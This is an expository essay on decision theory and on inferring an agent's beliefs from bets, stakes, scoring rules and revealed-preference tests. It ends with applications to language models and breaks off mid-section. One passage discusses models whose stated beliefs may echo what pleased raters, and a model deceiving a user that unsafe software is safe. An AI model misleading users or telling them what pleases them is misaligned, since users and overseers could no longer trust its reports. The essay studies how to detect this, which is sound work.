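# Inferring what an agent believes from choices that depend on the options offered

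## Beliefs, preferences and choices: what an observer sees

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are unsure how things will turn out. An agent is anything that selects among options: a person, a firm, a computer program. Most of the theory derives what an agent should do from what it believes and wants. An observer who infers beliefs from choices works in the opposite direction, starting with what the agent chose and trying to identify the belief and the preference behind it. Economists have long done this for preferences, under the name of *revealed preference*, and since the 1920s philosophers and statisticians have tried to do it for beliefs. Both tasks are difficult because a choice depends on belief and preference together, and the observer can't see either one separately.

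### The umbrella

An agent leaving the house can choose whether to take an umbrella. Carrying it has a disutility of 1, and getting wet has a disutility of 5. If the agent weighs outcomes by their probability and takes the umbrella, then five times its probability of rain must exceed 1, so it must put the chance of rain above 20%. If getting wet has a disutility of 20 instead, the same choice shows only that the agent puts the chance of rain above 5%. An observer who doesn't know how much the agent dislikes getting wet learns only that its probability of rain multiplied by the disutility of getting wet exceeds 1. The agent could be nearly certain of rain and mildly dislike getting wet, or it could think rain unlikely and strongly dislike getting wet.

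A *state* is one way the world may turn out, which the agent does not control. In this example, the states are rain and no rain. A *belief* is the probability, from 0 to 1, that the agent assigns to a state. *Utility* is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, so a loss of 5 is a utility of −5. The *menu* is the set of options open to the agent on one occasion, and an *act* is an option described by the outcome it would bring in each state.

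| Act | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | −1 | −1 |
| Leave it behind | −5 | 0 |

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities in its row, with the agent's beliefs as weights. For an act $f$ that brings outcome $f(s_i)$ in state $s_i$, it is

$$U(f)=\sum_i P(s_i)\,u(f(s_i)),$$

where $P$ is the agent's belief and $u$ its utility. An agent that puts rain at 0.3 gets −1 from taking the umbrella and 0.3 × (−5) = −1.5 from leaving it, so it takes it. The usual assumption is that agents pick the act with the highest expected utility on the menu. Nearly everything an observer can infer leans on that assumption, or on some replacement for it.

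More data may not show an observer what an agent believes. Suppose one agent puts the chance of rain at 30% and loses 5 by getting wet, while another puts it at 7.5% and loses 20. Both expect to lose 1.5 by going without an umbrella. The observer can vary the nuisance of carrying one as much as it likes by offering heavier or lighter umbrellas, but both agents will take any umbrella whose nuisance is below 1.5 and leave any whose nuisance is above it. The two accounts of belief and preference are *observationally equivalent*, meaning that they predict the same choices in all the data the observer can have.

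A belief or preference is *identified* if it is the same in every account that fits the data. Dufour and Hsiao (2008), in their dictionary entry *identification*, allow for a function of the unknowns to be identifiable when the unknowns themselves are not. In the umbrella example, the product of belief and cost is identified, at 1.5, but neither factor is. If the observer knows that getting wet costs between 5 and 20, the belief is *partly identified*. It lies between 7.5% and 30%, and that range will not shrink however many more umbrella choices the observer sees.

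This problem is different from having too few observations. In *The Identification Zoo*, a survey of how economists use the term "identification", Lewbel (2018) asks what an observer could know from unlimited data of a given type, before considering estimation from a finite sample. He also insists that identification always requires a model, meaning a set of assumptions about how the data came about. Even the modest conclusion about the product of 1.5 requires assuming that the agent maximises expected utility and that it carries umbrellas because of rain, not because it likes how they look.

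The observer therefore has to assume something about either the agent's beliefs or its preferences. Economists who study consumers mostly make an assumption about beliefs. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, notes that models of consumer choice usually assume that people know everything relevant about the goods in front of them, in which case their purchases do reveal their preferences. He also retells a case in which this assumption fails. Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because he mistakes it for avocado cream. An observer who concludes that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful will predict his later choices badly. The opposite strategy, which is the idea behind bets, is to assume something about preferences, for instance that the agent would rather have a prize than not, and to infer the belief from the choice.

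### From bets to beliefs

Frank Ramsey worked out the first method of this kind in 1926. In Bradley's reconstruction (*Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, 2004), Ramsey starts by looking for a proposition whose truth makes no difference to the agent and which the agent thinks is exactly as likely as not. An observer can identify one from the agent's choices. Suppose the agent prefers prize A to prize B, but is indifferent between a gamble that gives A if the proposition is true and B if it is false, and a gamble with the prizes swapped. Then the agent must assign the proposition a probability of one half.

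Once the observer has found a proposition that the agent considers fifty-fifty, the observer can use it to measure utilities. If the agent is indifferent between a prize and an even gamble between A and B, the prize's value is halfway between theirs. Repeating this with new pairs fills in the scale. The observer can then use these utilities to measure beliefs. Suppose A is worth 10, B is worth 0, and the agent is indifferent between a sure prize worth 3 and the gamble "A if it rains, B if it does not". The agent's degree of belief in rain is then 0.3.

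In 1937 the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed a simpler method, which infers beliefs from betting prices. If a ticket pays 1 when it rains, and an agent would buy or sell it for 0.30, the agent's belief in rain is 0.3. Baccelli (2017), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, points out that this works only for risk-neutral agents, who value each further unit of money as much as the last. An agent that owns nothing but the ticket, and whose utility is the square root of its money, would sell the ticket for as little as 0.09 even though its belief in rain is 0.3.

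Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) removed that restriction, and economists adopted his version. In Savage's method, an observer offers the agent a prize and lets it choose between receiving it if it rains tomorrow and receiving it if a coin lands heads twice in a row. If the agent chooses rain, it believes rain is more likely than two heads. Because the prize is the same either way, the observer needs to know only that the agent wants it, not how much. If the agent also considers all sequences of heads and tails of a given length equally likely, which similar comparisons can establish, its belief in two heads is one quarter and its belief in rain is higher. Comparisons with longer runs of tosses give increasingly precise estimates of its belief in rain.

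Bets let the observer separate the agent's belief in rain from its loss from getting wet. If bets show that the agent gives rain a probability of 0.3, and it will carry any umbrella that costs less than 1.5, then its loss from getting wet is 1.5 / 0.3 = 5. The umbrella choice alone could not separate the belief from the loss, because the loss occurred only if it rained. A bet adds a prize that the observer can attach to rain, to dry weather or to a coin toss.

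Savage proved that the method works for any agent whose preferences meet six conditions. The conditions, roughly paraphrased from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, are as follows. The agent ranks all acts, without cycles. When it compares two acts, it ignores states in which both have the same outcome. It ranks outcomes in the same order in every state. Which of two events it would rather stake a prize on does not depend on the prize. It prefers some outcomes to others. It can always divide events into less likely ones, for example by adding coin tosses.

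For such an agent, exactly one probability function can be combined with a utility function to reproduce its preferences as a ranking by expected utility. The utility function is fixed except for its zero and its unit, much as the same temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The agent's probabilities can be recovered from its ranking of acts only if a given outcome is worth the same to the agent in every state. Without that condition, more than one probability function fits the same preferences.

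The condition can fail in ordinary cases. Lemonade, to borrow the encyclopedia's example, is better on a hot day than on a cold one. The standard fix is to include the weather in the outcome, as in "lemonade in hot weather". But Savage's proof requires the agent to have preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including one that gives "lemonade in hot weather" on a cold day. No observer can offer that option, and it is hard to see how an agent could form a preference about it.

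Richard Jeffrey's rival theory of 1965 does without such impossible acts. Ethan Bolker proved the corresponding theorem for it, but the resulting probability is not unique. The same ranking can fit two probability functions that disagree even about which of two propositions is more likely. Savage's single probability therefore depends a good deal on choices that nobody could ever observe in full.

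Real agents also break the conditions. The best-known example is due to the French economist Maurice Allais. Many people would rather have $2,400 for certain than a draw in which 33 of 100 tickets pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many of the same people prefer a draw in which 33 of 100 tickets pay $2,500 to one in which 34 pay $2,400, where the remaining tickets pay nothing. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first preference requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to be greater than 0.33 × u($2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller. No utility function can satisfy both. Everyone knows the probabilities here, so the conflict comes entirely from the rule that is supposed to link belief and utility to choice. An observer who uses that rule to infer an unknown belief from people like these may get a number that doesn't correspond to anything they believe.

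### Acting as if, and believing

If an agent satisfies all of Savage's conditions, the theorem shows that it chooses *as if* it had a particular belief. This leaves open whether it actually has that belief.

According to *interpretationism*, a view in the philosophy of mind, a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes this formulation by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. On this view, a probability that fits an agent's choices across a wide range of bets is the agent's belief, whatever goes on inside the agent. *Realism* about belief, in the sense used here, takes a belief to be an inner state of the agent. This state normally helps to produce the agent's choices, but the choices may reflect it well or badly.

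Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that the theorem shows only that an agent chooses as if they had certain beliefs, and on its own gives no reason to conclude that they have them. They note that one can represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller, though it is still a machine. In their other example, Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now expects a certain course of action to endanger Irene Adler, and he values her being in danger, yet he still prefers the course that keeps her safe. Because his preferences are the same, Savage's theorem still assigns him the beliefs he had before the blow.

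An interpretationist will answer that the Holmes story is impossible, because a man who reliably protects Adler in every situation one could put him in does not want her harmed. Meacham and Weisberg anticipate this and reply that it adds an assumption about how belief, desire and preference are connected, which the theorem does not supply. That seems right, but the Holmes story also relies on an assumption, since it works only for someone who already accepts that a person could hold a belief that none of his dispositions to choose reflect.

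Their appeal to ordinary psychology is more convincing. Beliefs are connected to fear, memory and perception as well as to preference, and people who know that cockroaches are harmless will leave the room rather than brush one off the desk. An observer could explain this by a belief that cockroaches are dangerous or by a strong dislike of touching them. This is the umbrella problem again, and here most of us would say that one of the two explanations is wrong.

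An intermediate view treats the inner belief as a hypothesis that explains the agent's choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* says that the probability derived from those choices need not be the agent's actual belief, but suggests that inference to the best explanation favours taking it as such. The inference is stronger when the choices are more varied. A belief about rain that accounts only for carrying an umbrella explains very little, but if the same probability also accounts for the agent's bets, insurance and what they pack for a picnic, rival explanations become less plausible.

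In practice, interpretationists and realists both want the observer to collect more kinds of choice. They disagree about cases where even every possible choice would leave the agent's belief unsettled. If the agent at 30% and 5 and the agent at 7.5% and 20 would make the same choices in every situation, an interpretationist holds that there is no further fact about which belief is the right one to ascribe, while a realist holds that there may well be one, and that the observer would have to look at something other than choices to find it.

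### When the agent is an AI system

Instead of inferring people's beliefs from their choices, an observer can ask them what they believe. Baccelli treats asking as the direct approach to identifying beliefs and betting as the indirect one. The indirect approach is appealing partly because it is meant to find the beliefs on which the agent is ready to act. A language model, a program trained to produce text, will also answer questions fluently, but its answers are shaped by the same training as the rest of its behavior. If that training rewarded answers that pleased the people who rated them, the model's statements about its beliefs may reflect what pleased those people.

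Developers have practical reasons to care what a model believes. If a model assures a user that unsafe software is safe to install, it may have made a mistake that better information might correct, or it may have deceived the user, depending on whether it took the software to be safe. Smolin and Wilder note that deception means *knowingly* misleading someone, so a test for it requires some measure of belief. The suspect statement cannot serve as that measure. In their experiments, a single inferred number predicts the decisions of the most capable models well, which an interpretationist would count as strong evidence of belief and a realist as a reason to investigate further. Goldstein and Levinstein investigate both the internal representations of language models and their dispositions to act in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*

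Bets alone do not show what a language model believes, because the betting method assumes that the agent wants the prize. Most people clearly want more money, but the observer is also trying to find out what a language model wants, if anything. The assumption therefore needs a separate justification for language models.

Any agent's choices also depend on the options it faces, and an observer can make use of that. An option may become more or less convenient, as when the umbrella gets heavier. The set of options may change, as when a raincoat is hung beside the umbrella. Or the outcome may depend on other agents, such as a companion who might bring an umbrella big enough for two. In each case the agent may choose differently even though its belief about the rain hasn't changed.

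## What buying, selling and the size of a stake reveal at a given price

De Finetti's ticket pays 1 if it rains tomorrow and nothing otherwise. An agent buys one at 0.40 and, on another occasion but with the same belief about rain, refuses one at 0.70. If the agent is risk-neutral and has no other stake in the weather, its expected gain from buying a ticket at price $q$ is $p-q$, where $p$ is the probability it assigns to rain. The observer can infer from the purchase that $p$ is at least 0.40 and from the refusal that it is at most 0.70, but cannot tell from these choices whether it is 0.41 or 0.69.

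Risk aversion makes the upper bound inferred from a refusal unreliable, but not the lower bound inferred from a purchase. A risk-averse agent with no other stake in the weather never takes a bet on which it expects to lose money, so it won't pay 0.40 unless its belief is above 0.40. But it may also refuse bets on which it expects to make money. Suppose its whole wealth is 1 and its utility is the logarithm of its wealth, so that halving its wealth lowers its utility as much as doubling it raises it. A ticket at 0.70 would leave it with 1.30 or 0.30, and it would need a belief above 0.82 to accept. An observer who took the refusal to mean "below 0.70" could be quite wrong. Smaller tickets mostly solve this problem, since the agent would need a belief of only 0.701 to buy a hundredth of a ticket at the same rate.

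The observer can narrow the range by varying the price. If the agent buys at 0.40 and refuses at 0.70, the observer next offers 0.55. Each such offer halves the remaining range, so five bring it below one percentage point. The agent's belief is the price at which it switches from buying to refusing. However, an agent who notices that refusals bring lower prices has a reason to refuse tickets it would otherwise buy. To prevent this, experimenters have the agent decide in advance whether to buy at each price on a list, then draw one price at random and carry out the agent's decision at that price. The agent's answers don't affect the draw, so it gains nothing by refusing a price it would otherwise accept.

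### The size of the stake

Bettors choose amounts as well as sides, and a large stake looks like a sign of confidence. To turn it into a number, the observer has to know how the agent weighs gains against risks. Suppose the agent has logarithmic utility and wealth 1, and spends a share $s$ of it on tickets at price $q$. It gets $s/q$ tickets, so it ends up with $1-s+s/q$ if it rains and $1-s$ if it doesn't. Its expected utility is

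$$p\ln\left(1-s+\frac{s}{q}\right)+(1-p)\ln(1-s),$$

and setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero gives

$$s=\frac{p-q}{1-q}.$$

Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, derive the same rule and state it as a number of tickets. Gamblers call it the Kelly stake, after John Kelly, who showed in 1956 that it makes a bettor's money grow fastest in the long run. An agent with a belief of 0.6 facing a price of 0.4 spends (0.6 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or one third, of its wealth.

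An observer who sees the stake can use the formula to infer the agent's belief, but only if the agent has logarithmic utility. Suppose the agent believes the probability is 0.6 but, out of caution, stakes one sixth of its wealth, half what the formula gives. The observer solves $(p-0.4)/0.6=1/6$ and concludes that the agent believes the probability is 0.5. This can happen even when the agent is consistent and makes no mistake. An agent with utility $-1/w$, where $w$ is its wealth, is more risk-averse than the logarithmic agent, and its best stake at these odds is exactly one sixth of its wealth.

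The two accounts agree at a price of 0.40 and part company elsewhere.

| Price | Share staked: belief 0.5, logarithmic utility | Share staked: belief 0.6, utility $-1/w$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 29% | 21% |
| 0.40 | 17% | 17% |
| 0.50 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.60 | sells | 0 |

The size of a stake at one price depends on both the agent's belief and its caution, but stakes at several prices can separate the two. The price at which the stake falls to zero gives the agent's belief, and how fast the stake grows as the price drops below that level shows how cautious the agent is. This is a reason to prefer many small offers to one large bet.

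### What else the agent owns

Even the switching price can mislead if the agent has other money riding on the event. Take a farmer who will have wealth $w_R$ if it rains and $w_D$ if it stays dry. Buying a tiny amount of tickets at price $q$ gains $1-q$ per ticket in the first case and loses $q$ in the second, and the farmer weighs each by *marginal utility*, the value of one more unit of money at that level of wealth, written $u'$. The farmer is indifferent when the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

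$$p\,(1-q)\,u'(w_R)=(1-p)\,q\,u'(w_D),$$

$$q=\frac{p\,u'(w_R)}{p\,u'(w_R)+(1-p)\,u'(w_D)}.$$

With logarithmic utility, marginal utility is one divided by wealth. If the farmer gives rain a probability of 0.5 and will have 200 if it rains and 100 if it doesn't, then $q$ is 0.0025/0.0075, or one third. This is less than 0.5 because the ticket pays out when the farmer is richer. Insurance pays out when the buyer is poorer, so the buyer will pay more than the probability of the loss. If a homeowner with the same utility gives a fire a 1% chance and would have 100 after a fire and 300 without one, the homeowner will pay almost 0.03 for a ticket that pays 1 if there is a fire.

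Finance theorists call this price the agent's *risk-neutral probability*, because a risk-neutral agent would need that belief to switch between buying and selling at the same price. A farmer who assigns the event a probability of one half will switch at one third, and so will a neighbour who has no crops and assigns it a probability of one third. The observer can correct for the crops, but only after learning what the farmer owns and the curvature of the farmer's utility function.

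Nau (2001), in *De Finetti was Right*, accepts the consequence. Savage and most later theorists tried to separate belief from the value of money. Nau argues that no such pure belief exists, that de Finetti's betting rates are what there is, and that statistics and decision analysis lose nothing by working with them. For predicting the farmer's next small trade this seems right, since one third is the number that predicts it. It is less satisfying for anyone who wants to know whether the farmer expects rain. If the farmer sells the crops tonight at a fixed price, the switching price jumps from one third to one half, and the farmer has learned nothing about the weather. (An agent may also value money differently in different states for reasons that have nothing to do with wealth, which is a harder problem and comes later.)

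### Why a market price is not simply a belief

Prediction markets are exchanges for tickets of this kind, and people often quote their prices as probabilities. Manski (2005), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, asked what justifies the practice. He considered a large population of risk-neutral traders with fixed budgets. Each of them puts the whole budget on rain if their belief is above the price, and the whole budget on dry weather if it is below. Every rain ticket has a matching dry ticket, and the two together cost 1, so the share of all money that goes on rain must equal the price of the rain ticket. If budgets are unrelated to beliefs, this means

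$$q=\text{the share of traders whose belief is above } q.$$

From a price of 0.33, the observer can therefore infer that a third of traders put the probability of rain above 0.33, but not much about how far above. At a price of $q$, the mean belief could be as low as $q^2$, if the buyers' beliefs are barely above the price and the other traders are sure it will stay dry. It could be as high as $2q-q^2$, if the buyers are certain of rain and the other traders' beliefs are just below the price. The range is 0.25 to 0.75 at a price of 0.5, and 0.81 to 0.99 at a price of 0.9.

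Wolfers and Zitzewitz wrote their paper in reply to an earlier draft of Manski's. If traders have logarithmic utility, each trader's demand is proportional to their wealth times the gap between their belief and the price. Demands must sum to zero across the market, so the price equals the wealth-weighted average belief. Suppose all traders have the same wealth, half believe 0.9, and half believe 0.3. The price is then 0.60, the mean belief. If these traders were instead risk-neutral, as in Manski's model, the price would be 0.50.

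Wolfers and Zitzewitz also tried other utility functions. With beliefs spread evenly over ten percentage points, the price was typically within one point of the mean belief. The gap was larger when traders were risk-neutral, when they disagreed more widely, or when the price was near 0 or 1. Their real example was George W. Bush's re-election in 2004. On election eve the ticket cost $0.55, and polls found that about 62% of people thought Bush was more likely to win. They fitted several shapes of belief distribution to these two facts, and the mean belief was close to 0.55 for every shape and utility function they tried.

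This answers Manski's worry fairly well, since real traders do hold some money back. But the model assumes that the event affects traders' wealth only through the market, whereas elections also affect it through taxes and share prices. If traders on the whole would be richer under one candidate, the price of that candidate's ticket will be below their average belief, for the same reason that the farmer's price was one third. However the averaging works, an observer can learn little about a single trader from a market price. It only separates buyers from sellers, and some of them may have changed their minds after seeing what others would pay.

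### Paying for an honest report

Instead of searching for the switching price, an observer can ask the agent for a probability and pay it according to a *proper scoring rule*. Under such a rule, an agent that maximises its average payment does best by reporting its actual belief. The oldest is the quadratic rule, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier published in 1950. An agent that reports a probability $r$ of rain receives $1-(1-r)^2$ if it rains and $1-r^2$ if it doesn't. *Eliciting Probabilities* (Freeman, Pennock and colleagues, 2020) gives the payments for a few reports. The last column, added here, shows the average payment that an agent expects from each report if it believes the probability of rain is 0.6.

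| Report | Payment if it rains | Payment if it stays dry | Average at a belief of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.72 |

The loss from a dishonest report is the square of the distance between the report and the agent's belief. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) prove this in *Foresight Arena* by writing the average squared error of a report $r$ as $(r-p)^2+p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's belief. The agent controls only the first term.

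Each row of the table is a bet, and the agent picks a row by naming a number. The connection with ticket prices is exact. If the agent raises its report from $r$ by a tiny amount $d$, it gains $2(1-r)d$ if it rains and loses $2rd$ if it doesn't, which is what it would get by buying $2d$ tickets at price $r$. An agent that gradually raises its report from zero is therefore buying tickets at a steadily rising price, and it stops when the price reaches its belief.

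The quadratic rule therefore has the same weaknesses as ticket prices. If an agent has no other money and its utility is the square root of its payment, then when it believes the probability is 0.8, it does best by reporting about 0.74. The lower report slightly reduces its average payment but narrows the gap between the good payment and the bad one.

Edi Karni published a mechanism in 2009 that removes the problem by varying only the *chance* of a prize. The agent reports a number $r$, and the observer then draws a number $z$ at random between 0 and 1. If $z$ is below $r$, the agent wins the prize if it rains. If $z$ is above $r$, the agent instead enters a lottery that gives the same prize with probability $z$. Whatever the draw, a false report never gives the agent a better chance of the prize than a true one. Suppose the agent believes the probability of rain is 0.6. If it reports 0.8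 and the draw is 0.7, it gets a 60% chance of the prize, when a true report would have given it 70%. If it reports 0.5 and the draw is 0.55, it gets a 55% chance instead of 60%.

As in Savage's method, there is only one prize, so the curvature of the agent's utility doesn't matter. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance*, explain that Karni's method needs only two assumptions: the agent treats its belief in rain like any other probability, and it prefers a higher chance of the better prize. They show that any proper scoring rule with bounded payments can give the same protection if the observer converts the score into a probability of winning. Under the quadratic rule above, a report of 0.6 would earn an 84% chance of the prize if it rains and a 64% chance if it doesn't. *Explaining the BDM*, a guide to eliciting values from lists of two-way choices, similarly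 says that people will reveal their switching points truthfully under much the same two conditions, even if they don't maximise expected utility.

People still have to understand the procedure. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* compares two versions of Karni's mechanism in the laboratory, one in which participants declare a number and one that uses a clock. When enough participants were naive, the clock version recovered beliefs more accurately, partly because more people found the best strategy.

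However, Karni's mechanism does not recover the farmer's belief. A small prize paid if it rains comes when the farmer's wealth is 200, while a lottery prize may come in either kind of weather. With logarithmic utility, the farmer is indifferent between them when the lottery's chance is one third, and so does best to report one third despite believing that the probability of rain is one half. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2012), in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, study lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes, and show that an expert's other stakes in the event can influence the elicited probability. Karni's assumptions exclude such stakes, because an agent with them does not care only about the overall chance of the prize.

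### Testing whether any belief fits

So far we have assumed that the agent has a belief, which the observer is trying to measure. Revealed preference theorists also ask whether a set of choices is consistent with any belief at all. Their data usually come from budget choices, in which the agent repeatedly divides some money between rain tickets and dry tickets at prices that change each time.

Sydney Afriat's 1967 theorem addresses the weaker question of whether the agent is maximising anything. If the agent bought bundle A when it could have afforded B, it revealed that it likes A at least as much as B. Under the *Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference* (GARP), if a chain of such comparisons leads from A to B, the agent never buys B when A costs strictly less. As *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) states the theorem, a finite set of choices satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous,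 concave utility function that increases with every good would have produced them. Usually many such functions fit the same choices.

Suppose rain tickets cost 1 and dry tickets cost 2, and the agent spends 5 on one rain ticket and two dry ones when it could have bought two rain tickets and one dry one for 4. When the prices swap, it spends 5 on that second bundle, although the first would now cost 4. No utility function that values every ticket can account for both purchases, so they are inconsistent. Economists measure such inconsistency by how far they would have to shrink the budgets before the contradiction disappears. Here they would have to shrink them to 80% of their size, so the *critical cost efficiency index* is 0.8. Perfectly consistent choices score 1.

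A set of choices may pass Afriat's test without fitting any combination of one belief and one utility function for money. Echenique and Saito (2015), in *Savage in the Market*, found the exact condition for such a combination to exist, for agents that are risk-averse or risk-neutral. Their starting point is the agent's trade-off at its chosen bundle. Scale the prices so that a rain ticket costs $q$ and a dry one $1-q$. An agent that buys $x_R$ of one and $x_D$ of the other, and some of both, must satisfy

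$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{u'(x_D)}{u'(x_R)}.$$

This is the farmer's formula read backwards, except that the observer can now see the holdings. If the agent holds more rain tickets than dry ones, the last fraction is at least 1, because extra money is worth no more to an agent when it is richer, and so $p$ is at least $q$. An agent that holds more rain tickets at 0.40 and more dry tickets at 0.70 therefore has a belief between 0.40 and 0.70. Those are the bounds from the start of this section, but they now hold for any concave utility, because the agent can buy as little as it likes. If it buys equal numbers of both, and its utility has no kink there, its belief equals the price.

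An agent that tilts towards rain at 0.70 and towards dry weather at 0.40 would need a belief that is both above 0.70 and below 0.40, so no belief fits. The full condition extends this kind of contradiction to any number of states and occasions. Write $x^k_s$ for the payoff that the agent buys for state $s$ on occasion $k$, and $q^k_s$ for its price. Take any list of pairs of payoffs in which the first of each pair is larger, and in which every state and every occasion appears as often in first place as in second. The prices must then satisfy

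$$\prod_i \frac{q^{k_i}_{s_i}}{q^{k'_i}_{s'_i}}\le 1,$$

where the numerators are the prices of the larger payoffs. The balancing makes the unknown beliefs cancel, along with the unknown value of money on each occasion, and leaves only prices. Echenique and Saito prove that a belief and a concave utility function exist if and only if every such list passes. A computer can check this efficiently.

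One of their examples shows how much the condition adds to Afriat's. With rain tickets at 1 and dry tickets at 2, an agent buys two of each. With both at 1, it buys eight rain tickets and no dry ones. The choices satisfy GARP, since the agent couldn't have afforded the second bundle on the first occasion. But the even split at a price ratio of one to two points to a belief of one third, and putting everything on rain at equal prices requires at least one half. (Allowing a kink in the utility function doesn't help.)

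This agent may still have a belief about rain. Echenique and Saito construct a risk-averse agent that assigns rain a probability of exactly one half and makes both purchases. It ranks gambles by their chances of paying different sums, but not by expected utility. An agent that passes the test, in turn, may not have a single belief. Echenique and Saito also consider an agent that has a set of probabilities and judges each bundle by the one that makes it look worst. With two states and two observations, any data that fit this agent also fit one with a single belief.

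Most people fail such tests of expected utility. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, ran them on students and on a general sample of Americans. A majority made choices consistent with some utility function. When prices changed, they adjusted in the direction that expected utility predicts, but not by enough to satisfy it. Allowing for worst-case reasoning explained no more of their choices. For most of these people, an observer could therefore write down an objective that fits their purchases, but could not split it into a belief and a utility for money.

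### Applying the tests to language models

Andrews proposes running these tests on language models, whose choices are easy to collect. The evaluator generates betting or budget problems, has the model answer them in a fixed role such as a weather forecaster, and computes a penalty that is zero exactly when the answers fit the theory. One penalty, based on Afriat's theorem, is 1 minus the efficiency index, and it needs prices varied enough to avoid ties. Another, based on de Finetti's work, applies to stated probabilities and measures how much a bettor could win from them for certain. For Echenique and Saito's condition, Andrews counts one payoff as larger than another only if it is still larger after being multiplied by a factor $e$ between 0 and 1. The score, $E$, is the largest $e$ at which the choices pass, and the penalty is $1-E$. The agent that bought two of each and then eight rain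 tickets scores 0.25, because the contradiction remains until $8e$ is no longer larger than 2.

A developer could report these penalties or train a model to reduce them without knowing the right answer to any of the problems. A model that passes the test behaves as if it had some belief and some utility function, but Andrews warns that both "could be terrible". An observer who wants to know the belief can first use the test to see whether there is one to look for, then use the model's choices to narrow it to a range.

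As of August 2026, Andrews could find no revealed-preference test of subjective expected utility on language models, though tests of the weaker axiom exist. In the one Andrews describes in most detail, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 budgets to divide in four settings in 2023. It averaged above 0.997 on the efficiency index in each, better than human subjects, but the problems were easy, with two goods and fairly few budgets. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, set a harder test, putting five moral questions to 39 models in 161 rounds and restricting the available combinations of answers differently in each round. Seven models were more consistent than 95% of randomly generated sets of choices. About two would have been by luck alone, so the result suggests some real consistency, but most of the models, which are now rather old, did not pass. Neither experiment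 separates beliefs from preferences.

Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, tried to measure confidence directly through stakes. Six language models answered 100 questions in mathematics and logic. Three others, Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking, predicted whether each answer would be right. The predictors received each question, a short description of each answering model and, after every 25 questions, the results. In half of the 18 runs, they answered only yes or no. In the other half, they started with a million fictional coins and staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds, with instructions to finish with as many coins as possible.

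Betting raised accuracy from 79.1% to 81.5%, a difference that could easily be chance in so small a pilot. The stakes were more interesting.

| Stake in coins | Bets | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 871 | 73.9% |
| 1,001–10,000 | 2,249 | 76.0% |
| 10,001–40,000 | 2,110 | 89.1% |
| 40,000 or more | 170 | 98.8% |

Larger stakes went with better predictions, so the stakes carried information. Todasco also describes betting as a way to make the models' "internal beliefs visible", which is harder to support. At even odds the Kelly stake is $2p-1$ of the bettor's wealth, so a model that was 75% sure of a single prediction would stake half its coins. The rules capped each stake at a tenth of the starting sum and spread the coins over 150 predictions per round, so inverting the formula would not recover a model's belief.

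Pooling the rounds may also exaggerate the pattern. The average bankroll grew from 1 million coins at the start to 4.3 million before the last round, while accuracy rose from 75.3% in the first round to 87.2% in the last. Larger stakes would therefore have coincided with higher accuracy even if the models had staked the same amount on every prediction within a round. This doesn't fully explain the pattern, because 98.8% is well above even the last round's accuracy.

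In one run Qwen staked a single coin on every prediction in the first round and got 70% of them right. An observer who inferred its beliefs from its stakes would have concluded that it was almost undecided about all 150. It may have been, or it may have been keeping its stakes low until it saw some results. Its stakes rose in the next round, which fits both explanations. Todasco also concedes that the instructions gave the models little reason to care about the coins. Since the models answered only yes or no in the comparison runs, the pilot can't show whether an observer learns more from a stake than from asking for a probability.

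Profits are an even less direct guide to belief than stakes. Suppose an agent rightly believes that an event has a 60% chance, and can repeatedly buy tickets at 0.40. If it stakes a third of its wealth each time, its money typically grows by about 8% per bet. If it stakes two thirds, its money typically shrinks by about 2% per bet, although its forecasts are just as accurate. For this reason, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov object to ranking AI forecasters by trading profit. They cite an experiment in which six language models traded real money for 57 days. All six lost between 16% and 30.8% on the exchange Kalshi, while the average loss on Polymarket was 1.1%. Their own benchmark takes its questions from Polymarket but has the models submit probabilities, which it grades with the quadratic rule, so position size and appetite for risk don't affect the score. However, they calculate that detecting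 an average advantage of 0.02 in squared error over the market price would require about 350 resolved predictions.

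## When the bettor cares about the outcome or can change it

Mrs Smith is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Her husband is a surgeon who knows the procedure well, and she wants to know what he really thinks of her chances. A decision theorist offers to find out by having Mr Smith bet on the outcome. The farmer in the previous section had an uneven stake in the weather because of the crops, which an observer could in principle have looked up. Mr Smith will have the same money whether his wife lives or dies, but it may be worth less to him if she dies, and no financial records would show that difference. Economists call this *state-dependent utility*, meaning that the utility of a payoff depends on the state in which the agent receives it.

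The economist Robert Aumann raised the case in letters to Savage. Savage replied that the problem was serious, but added, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along" (quoted in Tsakas 2025, *Belief identification by proxy*).

### Four husbands

Baccelli gives Mr Smith four possible reactions to his wife's death. In all four, he values a sum of money $x$ at $x$ if she lives. The observer doesn't know the utilities and beliefs in the table, and tries to find the beliefs by Savage's method, asking which event Mr Smith would rather stake a prize on.

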